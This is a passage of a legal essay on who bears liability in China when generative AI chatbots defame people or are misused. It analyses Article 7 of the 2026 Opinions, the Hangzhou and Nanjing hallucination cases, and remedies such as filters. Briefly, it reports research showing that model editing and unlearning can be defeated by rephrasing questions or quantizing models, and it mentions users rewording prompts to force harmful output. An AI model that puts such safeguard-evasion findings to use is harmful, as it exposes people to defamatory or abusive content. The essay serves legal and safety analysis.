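Zhou Jiahai, quoted by 央视新闻 in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), gave a more concrete reason. Providers cannot review every answer in advance, but they can and should act once a rights holder has told them about a particular piece of content. Similarly, a forum with ten million posts a day cannot check them all for libel, but it can look at one post when somebody complains about it.

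The argument is good but incomplete, since it omits that the forum is excused partly because someone else wrote the post.

### Does a chatbot resemble a forum?

Cheng Xiao rejects the analogy in an article published in March 2026, six months before the Opinions. Cheng argues that the notice rule protects technical service providers, which transmit, store or link to material that users supply and take no part in creating or editing it. A generative AI service composes new text from its own data, algorithms and model, so Cheng regards the output as the provider's own act. In Cheng's view, the provider should therefore be liable for its own fault from the start, as a newspaper is, and not only after it receives a complaint.

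Cheng Xiao supports this with two arguments. First, developers control the model's design and training. They choose the data, instruct the people who label it, design the algorithm and decide what training should reward. They do not write individual answers, but they set the probabilities that every answer comes from. Second, the Interim Measures prohibit providers from generating false and harmful information and require them to respect other people's reputations. Cheng Xiao thinks these duties only make sense if the output belongs to the provider.

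The argument from duties is the weaker of the two. Chinese forums also have a statutory duty to deal with illegal posts, but that duty does not mean the forums wrote them. The argument from control is better, but influencing a system's answers in general is different from controlling one sentence about one pharmacist. Cheng Xiao concedes that providers cannot fully control what their systems produce, and would therefore hold them liable only for false statements that they could have prevented with the technology of the time.

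Cheng Xiao reports another objection from the American debate over immunity for internet platforms, and it seems harder to answer. When the law protects a forum, the victim can at least in theory sue the person who wrote the post. If the law gave an AI company the same protection, the victim of an invented story might have nobody to sue. In Lin's case, her manager asked an innocent question, and there is no author behind the chatbot whom she could sue instead.

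Several Chinese scholars nonetheless accept some version of the rule. Writing about copyright in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, Xiong Qi (2025) argues that courts have long applied the hosting rules to new kinds of online service and should do so again, even though AI content arises differently. Xu Wei goes further and would apply Article 1195 directly, without any analogy. Xu sees the notice rule as a ground for liability, not an exemption from it.

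Much of the dispute depends on whether the notice rule protects companies from liability or gives victims an additional ground for suing. If it protects companies, extending it to AI companies takes away claims that victims would otherwise have had, and Cheng Xiao is right to object that a company should not be shielded from liability for its own statements. If it is an additional ground, victims lose nothing. Lin can use it when the company ignores her, and can still sue under Article 1165 if the company was careless before she wrote. The wording of Article 7 favours Xu, because the court states only when a provider is liable. The heading favours Cheng Xiao's description, because in it the court tells judges to be "prudent" in finding providers liable. 人民法院报 also supports his description by calling the rule a "safe harbour", a term for protection from liability.

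German judges have combined the two views. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested damaging words after a person's name. As Cheng Xiao summarises it, the court held Google responsible in principle for the suggestions but normally liable only if it failed to check them after a complaint. A German court might well expect more of a chatbot's provider, because autocomplete suggests two or three words that other people have searched for, while a chatbot writes a paragraph that sounds researched.

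The type of AI service also matters. If a user asks an AI search tool about Lin and it copies a sentence from a local news site with a link, it behaves much like an ordinary search engine. If it merges an article about Lin with one about a convicted namesake, it creates a falsehood that was on neither page. According to 工人日报's *"AI幻觉"一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), the Nanjing court reasoned similarly, treating Baidu as a producer and publisher of content because its AI answers actively combined and processed information. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, concluded that the safe harbour did not fit the case. The Opinions, issued a few months later, do not distinguish between services in this way.

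The duty to act on a notice probably does not depend on the analogy. Once Lin has sent her screenshot and her police certificate, the company can foresee that the chatbot will give the next employer the same answer, and it has some means of preventing this. If the company does nothing, it is at fault under Article 1165 whether it resembles a forum, a newspaper or neither. On this view, Article 7 describes an easy case of ordinary negligence, and critics of the analogy could accept the article without agreeing that providers are not at fault until someone complains.

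The analogy leaves out a useful part of the platform rule, the reply procedure. A forum user can defend his post under Article 1196, but nobody has a comparable interest in defending a chatbot's answer. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that a regulator fined a restaurant owner for using spoiled meat, and the owner sends the provider a notice with a doctored document. The provider's easiest response is to stop the chatbot from mentioning the fine, and future customers will never learn that it was removed. Xu Wei doesn't think the missing reply procedure is enough reason to reject the notice rule. That seems right, but it is a reason for providers to read the evidence before they act. A provider that checks public records and finds the statement true has not infringed the owner's reputation and can safely refuse to remove it.

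### What it takes to stop an output

A forum complies with a notice by deleting the post, but a chatbot provider usually has nothing to delete. The story about Lin did not exist until the model generated it, and deleting the manager's conversation would not prevent the model from generating it again. Xu Wei therefore describes the provider's task as preventing a repetition, whereas a forum deals with an infringement that has already happened.

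A provider can intervene at several points between the question and the answer. An **input filter** checks each question and refuses some of them. It is quick to install and can be as simple as a list of names, but it blocks harmless questions and misses some that it should catch. If the company blocks Lin's name, the chatbot also stops answering questions about everyone else with that name, and a user can still ask about "the pharmacist who used to work at the shop by the east gate".

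ChatGPT users ran into such a filter in late 2024. The chatbot broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, the technology site Ars Technica reported that December. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but also from writing anything true about Hood or anyone else with his name.

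An **output filter** checks the answer before the user sees it, as the one in Hood's case appears to have done. A better version would block only answers that combine Lin's name with a crime. A filter that looks for fixed words such as "counterfeit medicine" can miss the same claim worded as "she did time over fake pills". The provider can instead have a second AI model check whether the answer repeats the claim in any wording. This catches most paraphrases, but it costs money for every answer checked, and it will block some harmless answers and miss some harmful ones.

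The filter's mistakes matter more when more people ask about the person. Suppose the chatbot would repeat a false story every time someone asked, and the filter catches it 99 times out of 100. If ten people a month ask about Lin, the story gets through about once in ten months. If 100,000 people a month ask about a famous actor, it gets through 1,000 times a month. The same filter might therefore be an adequate measure for Lin but not for the actor.

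If the chatbot searches the web before it answers, the provider can also **remove the source** of the error. This works well when a single bad page caused it, and it doesn't affect the rest of the service. It fails if other sites have copied the page, or if every page is accurate and the model mixed up two people. In the second case, the provider could give the model a short correction to read whenever Lin's name comes up, though models sometimes don't follow such instructions.

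The remaining methods change the model itself. **Model editing** alters the numbers inside a model that seem to hold a fact, and **unlearning** trains the model further until it stops producing certain content. Experiments with both have been discouraging. Patil, Hase and Bansal tested editing in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2024) and recovered supposedly deleted facts up to 38 per cent of the time. One of their attacks simply rephrased the question. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. On average, the models still had 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models by rounding off their numbers, which companies often do to save money, the figure rose to 83 per cent, so the training had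 apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Both teams worked with much weaker models than those of late 2026, and the methods may have improved since. A more basic problem is that editing and unlearning target something the model has learned, while the story about Lin may be a new guess that appears in one answer out of twenty. In that case, there is no stored fact to remove.

Xiong Qi sensibly argues that, in copyright cases, changing a model's parameters can count as a necessary measure when a specific prompt reliably reproduces the infringing content. This suggests that the model has memorised the content, so a parameter change has something specific to target. For output that appears only occasionally, it is more realistic to require filters.

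Only a company that controls the model can edit or retrain it. The app company in Lin's case rents access to the model from a laboratory, so it can filter questions and answers and remove sources, but it would have to ask the laboratory for anything more. A judge should not hold the app company liable for failing to take a measure it had no means of taking.

### How much is enough, and how soon

The Beijing News commentator 程 asked how courts would judge "necessary measures", and the court has not set a standard. A strict judge could read "stop generating" literally and hold the provider liable whenever the story reappears. Providers would then be liable even without fault, for a result none of them could honestly guarantee, and companies would be pushed toward crude name blocks like the one on Brian Hood. Xu Wei prefers a limited duty to prevent repetition, which depends on the business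 model and the state of the technology and ends after a time. The time limit is the least convincing part, because a prison story could still lose Lin a job in 2030 and keeping one entry in a filter takes almost no effort.

A more workable reading is that the provider must take the steps a competent company could take, check that they worked, and try again if the rights holder shows that they did not. A second notice from Lin would then carry more weight than the first. Courts already order such measures in copyright cases. The Guangzhou Internet Court ordered one AI platform to take technical steps to stop generating infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan, according to 新民周刊 (2025).

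Article 7 doesn't set a fixed deadline either. Under the Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretation on personality rights online, judges decide whether an ordinary platform acted in time by considering the type of service, the form and accuracy of the notice, and the kind and seriousness of the infringement. A judge could use the same factors here. Lin's notice is precise and the accusation is serious, so a few days seems more than enough time to install a filter. Retraining a model could take weeks or months. Article 14 of the Interim Measures suggests a way to combine the two, because it requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it promptly and also to correct the problem through measures such as further training. A provider could satisfy both requirements by installing a filter within days and improving its model months later.

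If Lin has evidence that delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, she can ask for an injunction under Article 8 of the Opinions without waiting to see whether the company acts. Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, explained that judges can order AI providers as well as users to act, according to Xinhua's *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026).

### Loss before and after the notice

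Suppose the shop manager reads the story about Lin on 1 March and hires someone else but keeps the story to himself. Lin loses 60,000 yuan in wages before she finds out why. On 10 April she sends the app company a valid notice, which it ignores. A judge later decides that three days would have been enough to block the story. On 20 May a hospital asks the same chatbot about her and withdraws a job offer, which costs her another 90,000 yuan. Her total loss is 150,000 yuan, and neither the manager nor the hospital has defamed her.

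If a former colleague had posted the story on a forum and caused the same harm, the colleague would owe all 150,000 yuan. The forum would be jointly liable for 90,000 of that, the enlarged part of the harm. Lin would at least have a claim to the earlier 60,000, though only against the colleague.

The chatbot example involves no colleague, and the result depends on how a judge reads Article 7. On a narrow reading, the provider is liable only for the additional harm from ignoring the complaint, as under Article 1195. On a broad reading, "the harm caused" means all the harm from the story. Under Cheng Xiao's approach, the judge would also consider whether the provider was careless before it received the notice.

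| Approach | Company ignores the notice | Company blocks the story by 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading of Article 7 | 90,000 yuan | 0 |
| Broad reading of Article 7 | 150,000 yuan | 0 |
| Cheng Xiao, company careless from the start | 150,000 yuan | 60,000 yuan |
| Cheng Xiao, company careful until the notice | 90,000 yuan | 0 |

The wording of Article 7 gives the broad reading some support. In the second half, on malicious users, the court expressly cites Article 1195, which limits the platform's share. In the first half, it mentions neither Article 1195 nor the enlarged part of the harm. Judges may suspect that the difference is deliberate, because the first half involves no user who could pay the rest.

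But the narrow reading is probably right, because the company's wrong under Article 7 is its failure to act after 10 April, which cannot have caused Lin to lose a job in March. The broad reading would also, oddly, make a company that reacts one day too late owe 60,000 yuan for a loss that its delay did not affect, while a company that reacts on the third day would owe nothing. Under the narrow reading, Lin bears the earlier loss herself unless she can prove that the company was already at fault in March. Article 7 does not specify whether she may bring a claim on that basis, and a provider will surely argue that the notice rule is the only basis for claims about hallucinations.

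As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a judgment applying this part of Article 7. This is unsurprising, since an ordinary civil trial in China can take six months before any appeal.

Awards may be smaller than in the example. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article on damages, Xu Wei (2025) argues that providers should not pay for downstream losses, meaning those that arise from what happens with the content after the AI generates it. A judge who agreed might well count both of Lin's lost jobs as downstream losses and award her a modest sum at the court's discretion. Xu also thinks awards should generally be low because a chatbot's answer usually reaches few people, and that payments for emotional distress are normally inappropriate. This is hard on Lin, because a single reader caused her 60,000 yuan in losses, and losing work is a predictable result of a false criminal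 record.

Xu's proposal for repairing a reputation is more helpful. The provider would send a correction to the users who had seen the false answer, or publish one on a special page. Xu considers an apology unsuitable for this kind of case, but the Nanjing court awarded Li Xiaoliang only a written apology. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, as well as damages for distress. A chatbot company that keeps its logs can look up which accounts asked about Lin, whereas a forum's operator seldom knows exactly who has read a post. If the company had written to the hospital on 21 May, Lin might have got the job back.

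## What providers must do before anyone complains

Lin lost the first job in March because of the false story, but she could not have complained then because she did not know it existed. Providers have duties even before they receive a notice. Otherwise, she would bear that loss of 60,000 yuan however careless the company had been. Lin could rely on these duties in two ways. She could argue that the story was so obvious that the company should have noticed it, which is the idea behind the red flag rule. She could also argue that a careful company would have guarded against stories of this kind, whether or not it ever saw hers, which would be ordinary fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code.

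### The red flag rule

Under the red flag rule in Article 1197, an internet service is jointly and severally liable with a user if it knew or should have known about the user's infringement and did not act. Its liability is not limited to the additional harm, as it is under the notice rule.

"Should have known" is the difficult part, because it makes a company answer for something it did not know. For ordinary platforms, under the Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretation on personality rights online, judges consider, among other things, whether the service edited or recommended the content, how obvious the infringement was, how many people saw it, what prevention was technically possible, and whether the service acted against repeats of the same content. A forum that keeps "Pharmacist Lin went to prison" on its front page for a week should have known about it, but it probably has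 an excuse if the sentence is on the fortieth page of a gardening thread.

The Opinions contain no article on this rule, but the court's judicial committee discussed it. 人民法院报 reports the committee's position that courts "will not rule out" using Article 1197 against companies that ignore an obvious possibility of infringement. Members of the drafting group also addressed the question, according to the newspaper, in a published commentary on understanding and applying the Opinions. The newspaper presents the commentary as confirming the court's firm stance, but does not quote the drafters' reasoning.

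The committee does "not rule out" the rule, which leaves judges to decide in each case whether to apply it. The newspaper first describes the trigger as an obvious *possibility* of infringement but later, when explaining the rule, as *facts* of infringement as conspicuous as a red flag. The first wording could reach much further, because every AI company knows that its chatbot might defame somebody. The second is closer to Article 1197, which refers to a user's actual infringement.

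Article 1197 has the same gap as the notice rule when a chatbot makes something up, because no user committed the infringement. A judge could apply the article by analogy, but the provider would then bear all the liability alone. Cheng Xiao, who rejects the comparison with platforms, would apply Article 1165 directly. The two approaches should usually produce the same result, because a company that should have noticed a damaging falsehood in its own service and left it there has been negligent.

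### The campus that did not exist

Before the Opinions existed, two courts had to decide what duties a provider owes, and they reached opposite results. The Hangzhou Internet Court heard a claim by Liang, whom a chatbot had promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong about a university campus. 工人日报 describes him as an applicant's relative. Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an report the court's reasoning in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

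Besides the AI's lack of legal personality, the court gave three reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating its own intentions.
- Social convention and business practice did not yet give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever declared itself willing to be bound by what the model generated.

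These three reasons would not apply to every chatbot. For example, the judgment should not protect a travel agency that tells its customers that its chatbot can approve refunds. The agency has chosen to deal with customers through the chatbot, and a customer who relies on an approved refund is acting reasonably.

Without a binding promise, Liang needed a tort claim. Treating the app as a product would have made the company liable without fault, but the court refused to do so. It reasoned that the app had no specific purpose and no workable standard for a quality inspection, that information is not usually highly dangerous by itself, and that the company could not sufficiently foresee or control what the model would generate. The court also feared that no-fault liability would hold back the industry. These reasons fit a chatbot that answers questions about anything much better than a tool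 that only calculates drug doses, which has a definite purpose and can be tested against a table.

The judges then asked whether the company had broken a duty. They had to, because Liang claimed only pure economic loss, meaning lost money or opportunity without any injury to his body, property or reputation. People cause each other such losses all the time, for example when a new bakery takes customers from an old one, so the loss alone does not show that anyone did wrong. The court distinguished three duties of care:

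1. **Prohibited content.** The provider must strictly review its output for toxic, harmful and illegal information that the law forbids.
2. **Warnings.** It must tell users clearly and conspicuously that answers may be wrong. Where a user has a major interest at stake, it must give an active warning at that moment.
3. **Reliability.** It must use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate.

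Campus locations are not prohibited content. The company met the second duty by placing warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it met the third by using document retrieval. Liang also lost on harm and causation. He said the answer had made him miss a chance to apply, but he offered no evidence, and the court found that the error had not materially affected his decision. Neither side appealed, and the judgment became final in January 2026.

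The court's reasoning is weakest on warnings. Choosing a university is arguably a major interest, yet the court accepted general notices and didn't require an active warning in the conversation. Liang didn't need one because he recognised the error himself. A school leaver who trusted the answer and missed a deadline would have a better argument that an active warning was required.

### The lawyer and the invented conviction

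The claimant who won was Li Xiaoliang, the Nanjing lawyer who sued Baidu. In late September 2024 he searched for his name and profession in Baidu's app. According to *"AI幻觉"编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), an account from the court system republished by Sina, the search page suggested a question about how many years he had been sentenced to. The "AI smart answer" stated that he had received three years in prison for causing an explosion, but no such judgment existed. The answer was presented as based on search results and appeared beside a photograph of Li in his professional clothes.

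According to this account, Baidu did nothing about Li's complaints. 法治网's account differs slightly, saying that the central falsehood never entirely disappeared. Li sued in the Nanjing Jiangbei New Area People's Court for more than 450,000 yuan in total and an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months.

Baidu argued that it was not at fault because hallucinations depend on how people phrase their questions, so it could not have foreseen this one. It also argued that the law should treat a technology provider as neutral. The court disagreed, finding that the text and picture together identified Li unmistakably and that the answer was open to the public. It held that Baidu, as the producer and publisher of this content, had a higher duty to review it and control risks.

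The court ordered Baidu only to apologize in writing. It did not order the company to delete the answer, because Baidu had deleted it by the time of the trial. It awarded no money, because Li had not proved his lost income, lost business or emotional distress. Baidu appealed, and by early June 2026 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court had upheld the judgment.

Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, offered a further explanation for the small award, telling 法治网 that the court had avoided burdening an immature technology too heavily and had left companies room for trial and error. That may explain the judges' caution, but it is a poor reason for refusing compensation. The age of the technology can affect whether Baidu was careless. Once a court has found that it was, Li should not receive less because the technology is new, since Li loses the same fee when a client hires a different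 lawyer.

### Why the results differ

| | Liang, Hangzhou | Li, Nanjing |
|---|---|---|
| False content | A campus | A prison sentence for a named man, with his photograph |
| Interest affected | Money and opportunity | Reputation, a personality right |
| Harm | None proved | Damage to reputation; no financial loss proved |
| Complaint before the lawsuit | Only to the chatbot, during the conversation | Lawyer's letter and email to the company |
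| Warnings | Prominent, and decisive for the court | No part in the reported reasoning |
| Precautions | Document retrieval, the industry's usual method | No effective check on an accusation of crime |
| Result | Claim dismissed | Written apology |

The type of right involved explains much of the difference between the two cases. The law protects reputation against everyone, so the Nanjing court could start from the injury and ask whether Baidu had an excuse. Liang had no claim unless he could identify a duty the company had broken. The likely damage also differs, because anyone can take a minute to check where a university's campuses are, while a client who reads that a lawyer went to prison will probably call another lawyer without checking.

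The company could warn Liang because he was the user. Li needed protection from what other people would read, and a notice to check important information relies on those readers, who have no reason to check for his sake. A warning can still help a third person if it stops readers from believing the claim. Cheng Xiao describes an American case in which ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. Walters lost, partly because the court held that nobody could reasonably have read the answer as a statement of fact. That argument is much weaker when the false answer appears at the top of a search page, where people go to find facts.

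It is less clear how much the complaint mattered. The reported reasoning rests on Baidu's role in producing the answer, not on its failure to react, which suggests that Li might have won without complaining. But he did complain, so a later judge could limit the decision to cases where the company ignored a complaint. Under the Opinions, Li could win solely because Baidu ignored his. The harder case, in which a company loses before anyone has complained, has yet to come.

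*"AI智能回答"误称律师"获刑三年"被认定侵权* (2026), a follow-up news report published in September on the portal 网易, reports Li as saying that he had received Baidu's apology and that its AI now seemed to block his name. If so, Baidu's AI now gives no answer about him instead of a false one, which is better for Li but not ideal for a lawyer whose clients look for him online.

### What a careful provider does in advance

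To comply with the Nanjing court's "higher duty", a company needs to know what the duty requires. Cheng Xiao would begin with duties that regulations already impose. The Interim Measures, for example, require providers to improve the accuracy of their training data and to check samples of the labels that people attach to it. The regulators' rules on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated text, images and sound, require providers to review both what users enter and what the system produces, by technical means or by hand. In Cheng Xiao's view, breaking a duty meant to prevent false output is enough to make a provider negligent. If the provider followed the regulations, the judge asks whether the technology of the time could have prevented the error. A Hangzhou court took a similar approach in a copyright case and also weighed the cost of safer designs.

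Cheng Xiao distinguishes between answers given with and without web search. If a user turns search off, the model answers from its own parameters and invents things more often, and a judge should consider how hard this is to prevent. With search on, the provider is more like someone who republishes other people's reports and must make reasonable checks. An answer with a working link to a page that supports it normally satisfies that duty, even if the page turns out to be wrong. If the link is fake, or no page anywhere contains the claim, the provider is negligent. Baidu would fail this test, because its answer cited search results for a judgment that did not exist. If the manager's app had searched the web before answering, Lin could make the same argument about her losses in March.

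How strict the duty is remains a problem, and Cheng Xiao has described it in two ways. In a comment on Liang's case, he called the duty to keep out illegal content an obligation of *result*, meaning that the provider is at fault if the content appears. In his article on reputation, he calls the regulatory duties obligations of *means*, which a provider fulfils by taking the required steps even if a falsehood gets through. The Interim Measures forbid services from infringing people's reputation. If defamation therefore counts as illegal content under an obligation of result, the company is liable for every false accusation its chatbot makes. That is in effect no-fault liability, which contradicts Article 3 of the Opinions.

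The obligation of means is the better reading for defamation, because a filter cannot detect a false accusation from the text alone. It can detect instructions for making a bomb that way, and it can detect that "Lin went to prison" accuses someone of a crime, but determining whether the accusation is false requires checking it against an outside source.

Several experts now propose roughly that check. Xu Minchuan, the Southeast University professor, argues that the provider could foresee that answers about criminal records were dangerous and prepare for them, so it did not have to foresee the exact sentence about Li. 法治网 also reports a proposal from Zhang Linghan, Fang Huiying and other scholars for two levels of care. Providers could simplify their review of answers about entertainment and everyday life. For an answer that accuses someone of a crime or other illegal conduct, they would have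 to consult an authoritative database or find several independent sources.

This would have protected Lin before she knew there was a problem, because the app would have found no source for the false conviction and left it out. It would sometimes leave out true convictions too, when only one local newspaper had reported them, and so deprive an employer or a tenant of information they have good reason to ask for. That seems acceptable for private individuals. But one well-researched article may be the only account of a mayor's crime, and a rule requiring several sources would help him hide it.

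### Two harder cases

Suppose users ask a chatbot about a famous actor 100,000 times a month, and one answer in fifty contains the false claim that the authorities punished him for tax evasion. That is 2,000 false answers a month. The actor's staff never notice, but if one in a hundred readers of those answers presses the button for reporting errors, the company gets 20 reports a month about the same man and the same claim.

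These reports are good evidence that the company should have known about the error, though they do not count as a notice under Article 7, which must come from the rights holder with proof of identity. After two or three months, the company would find it hard to explain why nobody had looked, especially if newspapers had written about the error or its own tests had found it. The company would then owe the actor compensation for the damage from that point on, even if he had never complained.

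If only ten people a month ask about Lin and one answer in twenty contains the prison story, a false answer appears every two months. At the same rate of reporting, the company would receive a report about once every seventeen years. The red flag rule therefore helps famous people most, and they also have lawyers and press agents to send notices for them. Lin has to rely on the general precaution against invented crimes.

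The actor's case becomes harder if the falsehood keeps changing, say from tax evasion in May to drugs in June and a hit-and-run in July. The company had never seen the July story, but it knew its system kept inventing offences for this man and could have checked any accusation against him more strictly. A judge should treat that pattern as the red flag. The company has a better excuse if the tax story comes from real news pages that the chatbot links to, at least until those pages publish a correction.

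**The medical feature.** Ms Gao took her weekly methotrexate every day because an AI told her to. This time, suppose the company's testers had found before launch that the system changed "weekly" to "daily" in one out of 200 answers about this drug. With 4,000 questions about it a month, the company could expect 20 dangerous answers a month. It launched the feature anyway, with a line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes.

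Article 1197 does not help Gao, because no user infringed anyone's rights and she could hardly have sent a notice before she fell ill. She still has a strong claim under Article 1165, because the company knew of a particular, possibly fatal error and told her only that errors occur. The Hangzhou court's list of duties also supports her, since a drug dose clearly involves a major interest. With about a day's work, the company could have shown a specific warning whenever someone asked about methotrexate, or replaced the generated answer with the text of the official leaflet.

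Now suppose the tests had shown only that the feature got one dose in 2,000 wrong, with the errors spread across hundreds of drugs in no pattern. The company knows the feature will hurt somebody but not how, and the only certain remedy is to withdraw it entirely from people who mostly get correct answers. Knowing about the fault should not by itself decide the case. The judge would have to compare the feature's errors with those patients would make without it, such as by guessing or misreading the leaflet, and ask whether checking answers against a dose table would have caught most of them. If a patient then reports a wrong dose of one drug, the company knows about the problem with that drug, and that knowledge applies to every later patient, not only the one who complained.

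### A general duty to monitor?

Providers have a serious objection to this. Everybody in the industry knows that models hallucinate, and a company with a million conversations a day can be sure that some contain a false accusation. If this general awareness counts as knowledge, every provider "should have known" about every falsehood and would have to check every answer to be safe. The notice rule would then have no purpose, and neither would the court's instruction in Article 7 to be prudent in finding providers liable. 工人日报 notes that the Hangzhou court considered it beyond existing technology to check the accuracy of everything a model generates. Cheng Xiao explains that the EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce forbids member states to impose a general duty on companies to monitor the content they transmit or store for others.

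Knowing that an AI system makes errors is different from knowing about a particular error. A railway company knows that some passengers will leave bags on its trains, but it does not know about the bag under seat 14 until somebody sees it. The red flag rule requires something that points to a specific error, such as the 20 reports about the actor, a newspaper article or a test result. Chinese courts already make this distinction in copyright cases, where a judicial interpretation bars them from finding a platform at fault merely because it did not search for infringements by its users.

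The precautions under Article 1165 are harder to defend in this way, because a check on accusations of crime does examine every answer. The defence has to be that providers in China already examine every answer. The deep synthesis rules require them to check for illegal content, and they could not meet the Hangzhou court's strict duty without checking. Adding one more category increases computing costs and causes some delay, but the service is already supervised. The European comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the ban protects companies that store other people's words, and a chatbot's provider supplies the words itself.

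The remaining objection is that providers have an incentive to block too much. A company that fears liability for false accusations can refuse to discuss anyone's wrongdoing or block a person's name, as seems to have happened to Li. Courts can limit this by making the claimant identify what the provider missed, either a sign that pointed to this falsehood or a check that competent companies were using at the time and that would probably have stopped it. Lin can name such a check if other chatbots were already looking for a source in March before they accused a private person of a crime. If none were, she will probably have to bear the 60,000 yuan herself.

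## Users who cause harm with AI

Unlike the shop manager in Lin's case, who asked an innocent question and got a false answer, some users deliberately reword prompts until the AI produces the harmful content they want. The second half of Article 7 applies to these users. Under the text published by the Supreme People's Court, users are liable if they maliciously induce a generative AI, through infringing prompts or other means, to produce infringing content that harms someone. If the rights holder then sends the provider a valid notice and the provider does not take necessary measures in time, the provider becomes liable alongside the user.

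Cheng Xiao describes a case of this kind that the Beijing Internet Court had already decided. A user named Sun took the profile portrait of another member of a photography chat group, used AI to turn it into a cartoon with bare breasts, and posted it to the group. The victim objected several times, but Sun made more such pictures, with deformed bodies, and sent them to the victim privately. The court called the software a tool and held Sun responsible because Sun had decided to make and post the picture, knowing how it would affect the victim's reputation. Sun's intention was obvious because Sun had ignored the objections.

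The finding on reputation covered only the picture in the group, because nobody else saw the private messages. Those messages may still have infringed other personality rights. The app's failure to refuse Sun's request might be a reason to sue its provider as well, but it does not excuse Sun.

### How the user and the provider split the loss

In an invented example, Mr Pei uses an AI video app to put the face of his former partner, Ms Tang, into a sexual video, which he sends to parents at the school where she teaches. By 10 June, when she sends the app's provider a valid notice, she has lost 30,000 yuan in private tutoring fees. The provider ignores the notice, and Pei makes more videos with the same app, which cost her another 70,000 yuan.

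Pei owes Tang the whole 100,000 yuan. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the provider is jointly and severally liable with him for the enlarged part of the harm, here 70,000 yuan. That 70,000 is part of the 100,000 Pei owes, so Tang can collect 100,000 yuan in total, not 170,000. The table shows what she would receive.

| | Pei can pay | Pei has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Provider ignores the notice | 100,000 yuan | 70,000 yuan |
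| Provider blocks further videos in time | 30,000 yuan | 0 |

If Pei has no money, Tang bears the first 30,000 yuan of the loss herself, unless the provider was already at fault before she notified it, for example because it knew what Pei was doing. A provider that has paid Tang can try to recover Pei's share of the later loss from him.

The example assumes that the provider could have prevented all of the later loss by acting quickly, which is often untrue. The provider can block Pei's prompts, and the deep synthesis rules require providers to act against users who produce illegal content, for example by suspending their service or closing their accounts. But the provider usually cannot delete a video that Pei has already uploaded to another company's site. If the 70,000 yuan loss came entirely from people sharing the first video, the provider's delay did not cause it, and the provider should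 owe nothing under Article 1195. Tang should therefore notify the site that hosts the video as well as the company whose AI made it.

Comparing the provider to an internet forum works better here than for hallucinations, because a user committed the wrong. Even Cheng Xiao, who rejects the comparison, accepts that the provider need not bear all the consequences, since users' conduct and the limits of the technology also contribute to the harm.

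The notice rule should not protect an app built for abuse. A company that advertises that its software can undress anyone in a photograph knows what its customers are doing, even without a letter from Tang. Article 1169 of the Civil Code makes a person who helps another commit a tort jointly liable, so Tang would have a good argument for claiming the first 30,000 yuan from that company too.

### What "maliciously" excludes

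The court does not define "maliciously". Xinhua's English report, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), and Zhao both use "deliberately" instead. The Chinese word, *eyi*, can mean knowing about a wrong or wanting to do harm. A sensible reading is that the user knows the content would violate someone's rights and wants it anyway, for a use that would harm that person. Requiring personal hostility would be too narrow, because someone who sells fake nude pictures may have nothing against the women in them. Requiring only that the user act deliberately would cover almost everyone who types a prompt.

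Suppose a food blogger confuses two restaurants and asks a chatbot to summarise the food-poisoning scandal at Wang's noodle shop. There was no scandal there, but the chatbot invents the details. The blogger believed the scandal was real, so the prompt was careless rather than malicious. If the blogger publishes the summary, Wang can still sue for negligence under Article 1165. Because the blogger wasn't malicious, a judge would probably treat the invented details as content that the AI generated automatically, and the first half of Article 7 would apply if the provider ignored Wang's notice.

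Satire is harder to judge. A comedian who asks for a sketch in which a property tycoon builds towers out of playing cards wants to mock him, but this isn't malicious in the relevant sense because nobody will take the sketch for fact. A video with the tycoon's realistic face is riskier, because Article 4 generally requires his consent. The Civil Code allows some uses of a likeness without consent, such as necessary news reporting, but it doesn't list satire, so the comedian would have to rely on the public interest exception. Obvious satire can also be an insult, as Sun's cartoon was, even though nobody could have mistaken it for a photograph.

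A safety researcher may ask a model for lies about a real politician to test its filters. She would be acting "deliberately", because she knows that the content would be defamatory, but not "maliciously" if she only reports the failure to the provider. She has also harmed nobody's reputation if the lies go no further. If she publishes them with the politician's name, she takes a risk that she could avoid by blacking out the name or testing with an invented person. The same reasoning protects Lin when she asks the chatbot about herself to collect evidence. A provider should not be able to call her a malicious user for repeating the manager's question.

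Finally, someone may republish a hallucination in good faith, as the shop manager did when he sent the story about Lin to a chat group. The second half of Article 7 does not apply to him because he did not induce the AI to produce the story and he believed it was true. But Lin can still sue him under Article 1165 if he was careless to forward the story without checking it.

### How far users must check what AI tells them

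*生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong, China University of Political Science and Law, 2025) derives AI users' duty of care from a German doctrine that requires people to protect others from certain dangers they create or control. In one of the old cases behind the doctrine, a Hamburg haulage firm sent out a wagon with only one driver, so thieves could take the goods whenever he stepped away. In another, a vet called in to slaughter a cow with anthrax failed to protect a butcher who had a wound on his hand. The firm and the vet were both professionals who could foresee the danger and were well placed to prevent it.

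Liu and Ma argue that AI users are often in that position, because a provider cannot inspect every output, while the user sees the answer, decides what to do with it and gets the benefit. They would hold users to what a reasonable person of the same occupation and age group would notice. The duty covers only content that is obviously illegal, discriminatory or false, and risks the provider has told the user about.

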